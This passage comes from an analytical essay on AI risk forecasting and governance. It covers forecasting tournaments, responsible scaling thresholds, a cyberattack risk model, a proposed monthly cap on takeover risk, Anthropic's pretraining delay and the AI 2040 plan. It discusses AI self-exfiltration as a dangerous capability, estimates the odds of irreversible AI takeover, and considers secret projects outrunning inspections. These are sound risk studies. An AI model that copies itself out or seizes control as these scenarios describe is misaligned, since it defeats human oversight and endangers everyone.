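Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the institute also had participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded them for accuracy. This method is called reciprocal scoring. The fifth of superforecasters who were most accurate at this put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the most accurate fifth of experts put it at 0.24%. Better forecasters may worry less about AI, but the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot. They were no better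 than the experts at predicting the experts' answers. The most accurate fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

Hadshar's article sets these medians beside earlier estimates, including Carlsmith's and Ord's, but some of the comparisons are misleading. For AI catastrophe, it lists 14% for Carlsmith, the product of his probabilities for his first four premises. The fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, while the tournament's question was about the deaths of some 800 million people. A disaster could easily do that much damage while killing far fewer people. Ord's 10% includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. These numbers therefore differ partly because their definitions differ. The comparison shows that the organizers knew the earlier work, but not that it affected anyone's forecast.

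The tournament had also asked about several inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, such as the price of computing power and spending on the largest training run. The institute put the forecasters' answers into the model and got a later date for transformative AI than Cotra had. A model with separate inputs is useful for this comparison because it shows how much of a disagreement about dates comes from disagreement about computing prices and training budgets.

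There is much less evidence that arguments changed anyone's probabilities. Months of discussion, with prizes for good written explanations, hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The institute then had a smaller group, made up of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, read and debate for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

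### Would better dates have changed their minds?

A model of arrival dates could reduce this disagreement if the skeptics gave low risk estimates only because they expected advanced AI to come late. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median risk by 2100 rose from 0.225% without that condition to 1% with it, while the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%.

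A superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would put the risk at about 1%, still below the experts' estimate before they assumed anything about dates. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AI arrives. Even an accurate timelines model doesn't address that, and nobody can test the models that do, such as Carlsmith's.

The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. This is a good reason to prefer the experts' dates, but a weaker reason to prefer their risk estimates, because even fully correcting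 the dates would change the superforecasters' risk estimate only about fourfold.

The tournament also showed that people can agree on a decision while disagreeing about the probability behind it. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, and when the final survey asked them to allocate a hypothetical $50 billion from scratch, they gave more to nuclear risk than to AI. They presumably favored AI for the extra $10,000 because they thought it was underfunded relative to nuclear risk. A funder with a little extra money might therefore make the same choice whether the probability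 was 3% or 0.4%.

It is hard to tell whether the models influenced surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, depending on how the question was worded. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys is a more likely cause of this large change than any forecasting model. The same researchers did not expect machines to be able to do every *occupation* until 2116, which suggests that many of them had no settled view for a model to change.

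### Thresholds instead of probabilities

AI companies' safety policies mostly do not address how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other companies followed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that under these policies, a company tests each model for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself onto other computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a model passes a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. The same rules apply whether the capability arrives in 2027 or 2047, so the company does not need a probability distribution over arrival dates.

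Karnofsky (2024) defended this approach in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Operators in some industries, such as nuclear power, regularly carry out extensive risk assessments, but he thought the research needed for something comparable in AI could easily take decades. He argued that companies should instead publish rough "if-then" commitments early and improve them as they learn, even though the first versions would be vague and poorly justified. He recommended this method, which does not need the probabilistic models, even though he knew those models well from his time at Open Philanthropy.

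Setting a threshold only postpones the hard judgment, because someone must still decide which capability is dangerous enough to matter. Thresholds are also easy to change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests to warn that a model was approaching it, before training a model that needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, its policy described the fourth level's thresholds only in general terms. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version of the policy was outdated.

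The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also uses tiers of risk defined largely by capability. But it asks the companies that sign it to estimate when their AI models will pass the next tier. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. A company could use something like the AI Futures Model for this, though the code does not require a forecasting model.

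Governments' scientific advisers have been more reserved about the overall danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, says experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. IFP examined the case for slowing down that over 1,300 employees of AI companies had endorsed in July 2026. It found empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but considered the resulting acceleration and its risks less well understood. In terms of the AI Futures Model, IFP was more confident about the first stage, up to automated coding, than about later stages. It still thought some preparation was justified, again without relying on an agreed probability.

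### A risk model for cyberattacks

Risk modeling has gone further where the harm is smaller and more familiar. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of how AI could help people carry out cyberattacks. Each covers one kind of attacker and target. The expected harm per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI used a standard catalog of hacking techniques to divide each attack into steps, and estimated the chance of success at each step. Human experts and language models simulating experts then estimated how much an AI with given scores on two tests of hacking ability would change each factor. A Monte Carlo simulation combined these estimates.

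In an invented example of how the factors combine, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year. An attempt succeeds if the group gets into a network (20%), spreads through it (40%) and avoids detection for long enough (25%), which gives a 2% chance of success. With 1,000 attempts and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the chance of getting in to 30%, and the other factors stay the same, the expected harm rises to $27 million a year.

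| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 54 |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $27 million |

No single change is larger than 50%, but the harm nearly triples. A company that tested only whether an AI makes hackers more skillful would miss nearly half of the extra harm. Even at the old success rate, 1,800 attempts would cause $18 million in harm, so $8 million of the $17 million increase comes from the greater number of attempts, which no test of skill would detect.

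The model's weakest step is the one from test scores to real attacks, which relies on judgment. However, insurers and police record cyberattacks every year, so people can compare the model's results with what happens and correct it. The method resembles Carlsmith's chain of premises and The Uncertain Future's simulation, but the resemblance is weak evidence that it was borrowed from them, because engineers have long used the same techniques to assess nuclear plants.

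### A monthly limit on the risk of takeover

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested regulating existential risk directly, with independent assessors estimating how much each AI company is creating and the government setting a maximum. In an example with made-up numbers, companies at full speed take a year and a half to get from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation reduces the chance of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

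The survival formula gives a similar figure if the transition still takes 18 months. Three companies each running a 1% risk a month for 18 months produce a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. But the rule is meant to slow companies down, and if the transition took three years at the same monthly limit, the total could reach 66%, not far below the 75% without regulation. To keep it at 40%, the limit would have to be just under 0.5%. A monthly limit suits a state risk, which grows with time, but much of the danger here is a step risk, so a regulator would also need to limit the risk per unit of progress or set a risk budget for the whole transition.

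The group acknowledged that a 1% risk of takeover each month is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate. The group also conceded that the assessors' estimates would be subjective, that companies would press them for lower numbers, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. By December the group preferred, for now, to limit the computing power used for AI research. Auditors can measure computing power, but nobody can reliably measure a 1% chance of takeover.

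### Funders, politicians and Anthropic

Some funders have sought out probabilities to guide their spending, as Open Philanthropy did with Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. The Future Fund made this link unusually clear in 2022 by offering prizes for arguments that would move its probabilities about AI past stated thresholds, because it expected such changes to affect its grants. Hadshar lists the fund's estimate of AI risk by 2070 as 5.8%, and the lower threshold for a prize as 1.4%. The fund collapsed that November with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder financed it, so nobody learned whether a winning entry would have changed its grants.

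Less is documented about what politicians took from the models. Axios reports that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, but this does not show that the scenario changed any policy.

The most important decision of 2026 to slow AI development came from a company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that one of the two things that convinced him was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. That reason came from observing recent progress rather than from a forecasting model. Forecasters were reacting to similar evidence. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their dates in November because METR's measurements at Anthropic implied that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

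On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment. Neither reason depends on a probabilistic model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 further employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues.

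### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. A day after the announcement, Lifland (2026) reported a median of only two to three days in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The estimate is small because the delay applies to only one training run. During the six weeks, staff can still run experiments and improve their algorithms, so the run starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November. In a model of self-accelerating research, the main loss is that the new AI starts helping researchers six weeks late.

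A rough calculation, much simpler than the AI Futures Model, shows the size of this loss. If the new AI makes progress faster by a fraction g, getting it D days late sets progress back by

D × g / (1 + g)

With D at 42 days, the delay is 2.4 days if the new AI speeds progress up by 6%, and 14 days if it speeds progress up by 50%. The result therefore depends on how much better the next model is at AI research than the one already in use, the same uncertain quantity that the forecasters had so much trouble with in November. If the employees who moved to safety work had been important to capabilities research, the true delay would be longer. If a rival reached the same capabilities first, Anthropic's pause might not change the date at all.

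Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, since six weeks can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figure also doesn't measure what Anthropic hoped to gain, because six weeks of security work could be valuable even if the capabilities arrived on the same day.

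### Waiting before using each new model

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects on two milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (TED-AI). Gould and Bostock estimated the effect on superintelligence with the same group's model:

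| Wait | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

Lifland's figures assume, generously in his view, that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model and, for the longer wait, that it starts in January 2027. Even so, the delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slower development might provide. Gould and Bostock point out that researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

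A rule that makes researchers wait before using new AIs would delay superintelligence by longer than the wait, because the loss accumulates. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability of the AIs doing the research, and that this ability would double every 120 days without the rule. If researchers always use AIs from 60 days earlier, each doubling takes about 157 days, and the total delay after three and a half doublings is about 130 days. The wait has more effect when progress is fast, because a 60-day-old model is then further behind. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should therefore expect the rule to do little harm, which makes it easier for both sides to accept.

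These results depend on the model's structure as well as its numbers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, and that the number of experiments depends on computing power. It concludes that if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon of AIs also grows half as fast, so a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen. The model does not include AI assistance as an input, so a waiting period would have no effect in it, while a limit on chips would have a large one. Its assumptions also rule out an AI that rapidly improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, the possibility that most worries the AI Futures Project.

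### The modeling behind AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's own plan, *AI 2040*, aims to delay superintelligence by ten years. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone it from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040.

In the plan, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centers that each side can inspect. They allow AI to progress steadily in the early 2030s, then stop once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives two of the estimates the plan depends on: inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

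The second estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A project with 1.5% of the chips would need software 67 times as efficient to match a project with all of them. If its software improved fivefold a year, the rate Kwa assumed for current AI, it would close that gap in less than three years. A secret project would probably improve its software much more slowly, because it could run far fewer experiments. But a decade is plausible only if progress is that much slower and no one else publishes the missing ideas.

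In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that restrictions on large data centers would not avert extinction if researchers could still discover and publish a far more efficient algorithm, and called for strict limits on sharing research. Another replied that the plan does include significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Keeping research secret would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether what companies are doing is safe. And if both governments secretly had an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

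The plan sets an end date because waiting has risks too. At the 0.2% annual hazard used in the earlier delay calculations, other dangers would add at most about two percentage points of risk over ten years. Astral Codex Ten considers the collapse of the agreement a bigger danger. It notes that the arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they lapsed, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not last nearly as long. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. A plan that needs only ten years is therefore much less likely to fail this way, provided ten years is enough to solve alignment.

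The authors also modeled the economy, partly to show that people would not have to give up growth. In a footnote to the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. This is far faster than any growth in economic history, and assumes that AIs can do most work and build the machines they need. If growth were much slower, the large payment the plan promises every citizen would be harder to deliver, and public support for the agreement might be harder to maintain.

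Semafor described the plan as a bit like a fairy tale, in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He does not expect the plan to be carried out either, and gave it a 5–20% chance in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize. If it were carried out, he put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 15%, higher than the median that either group in the 2022 tournament gave for an AI catastrophe this century.
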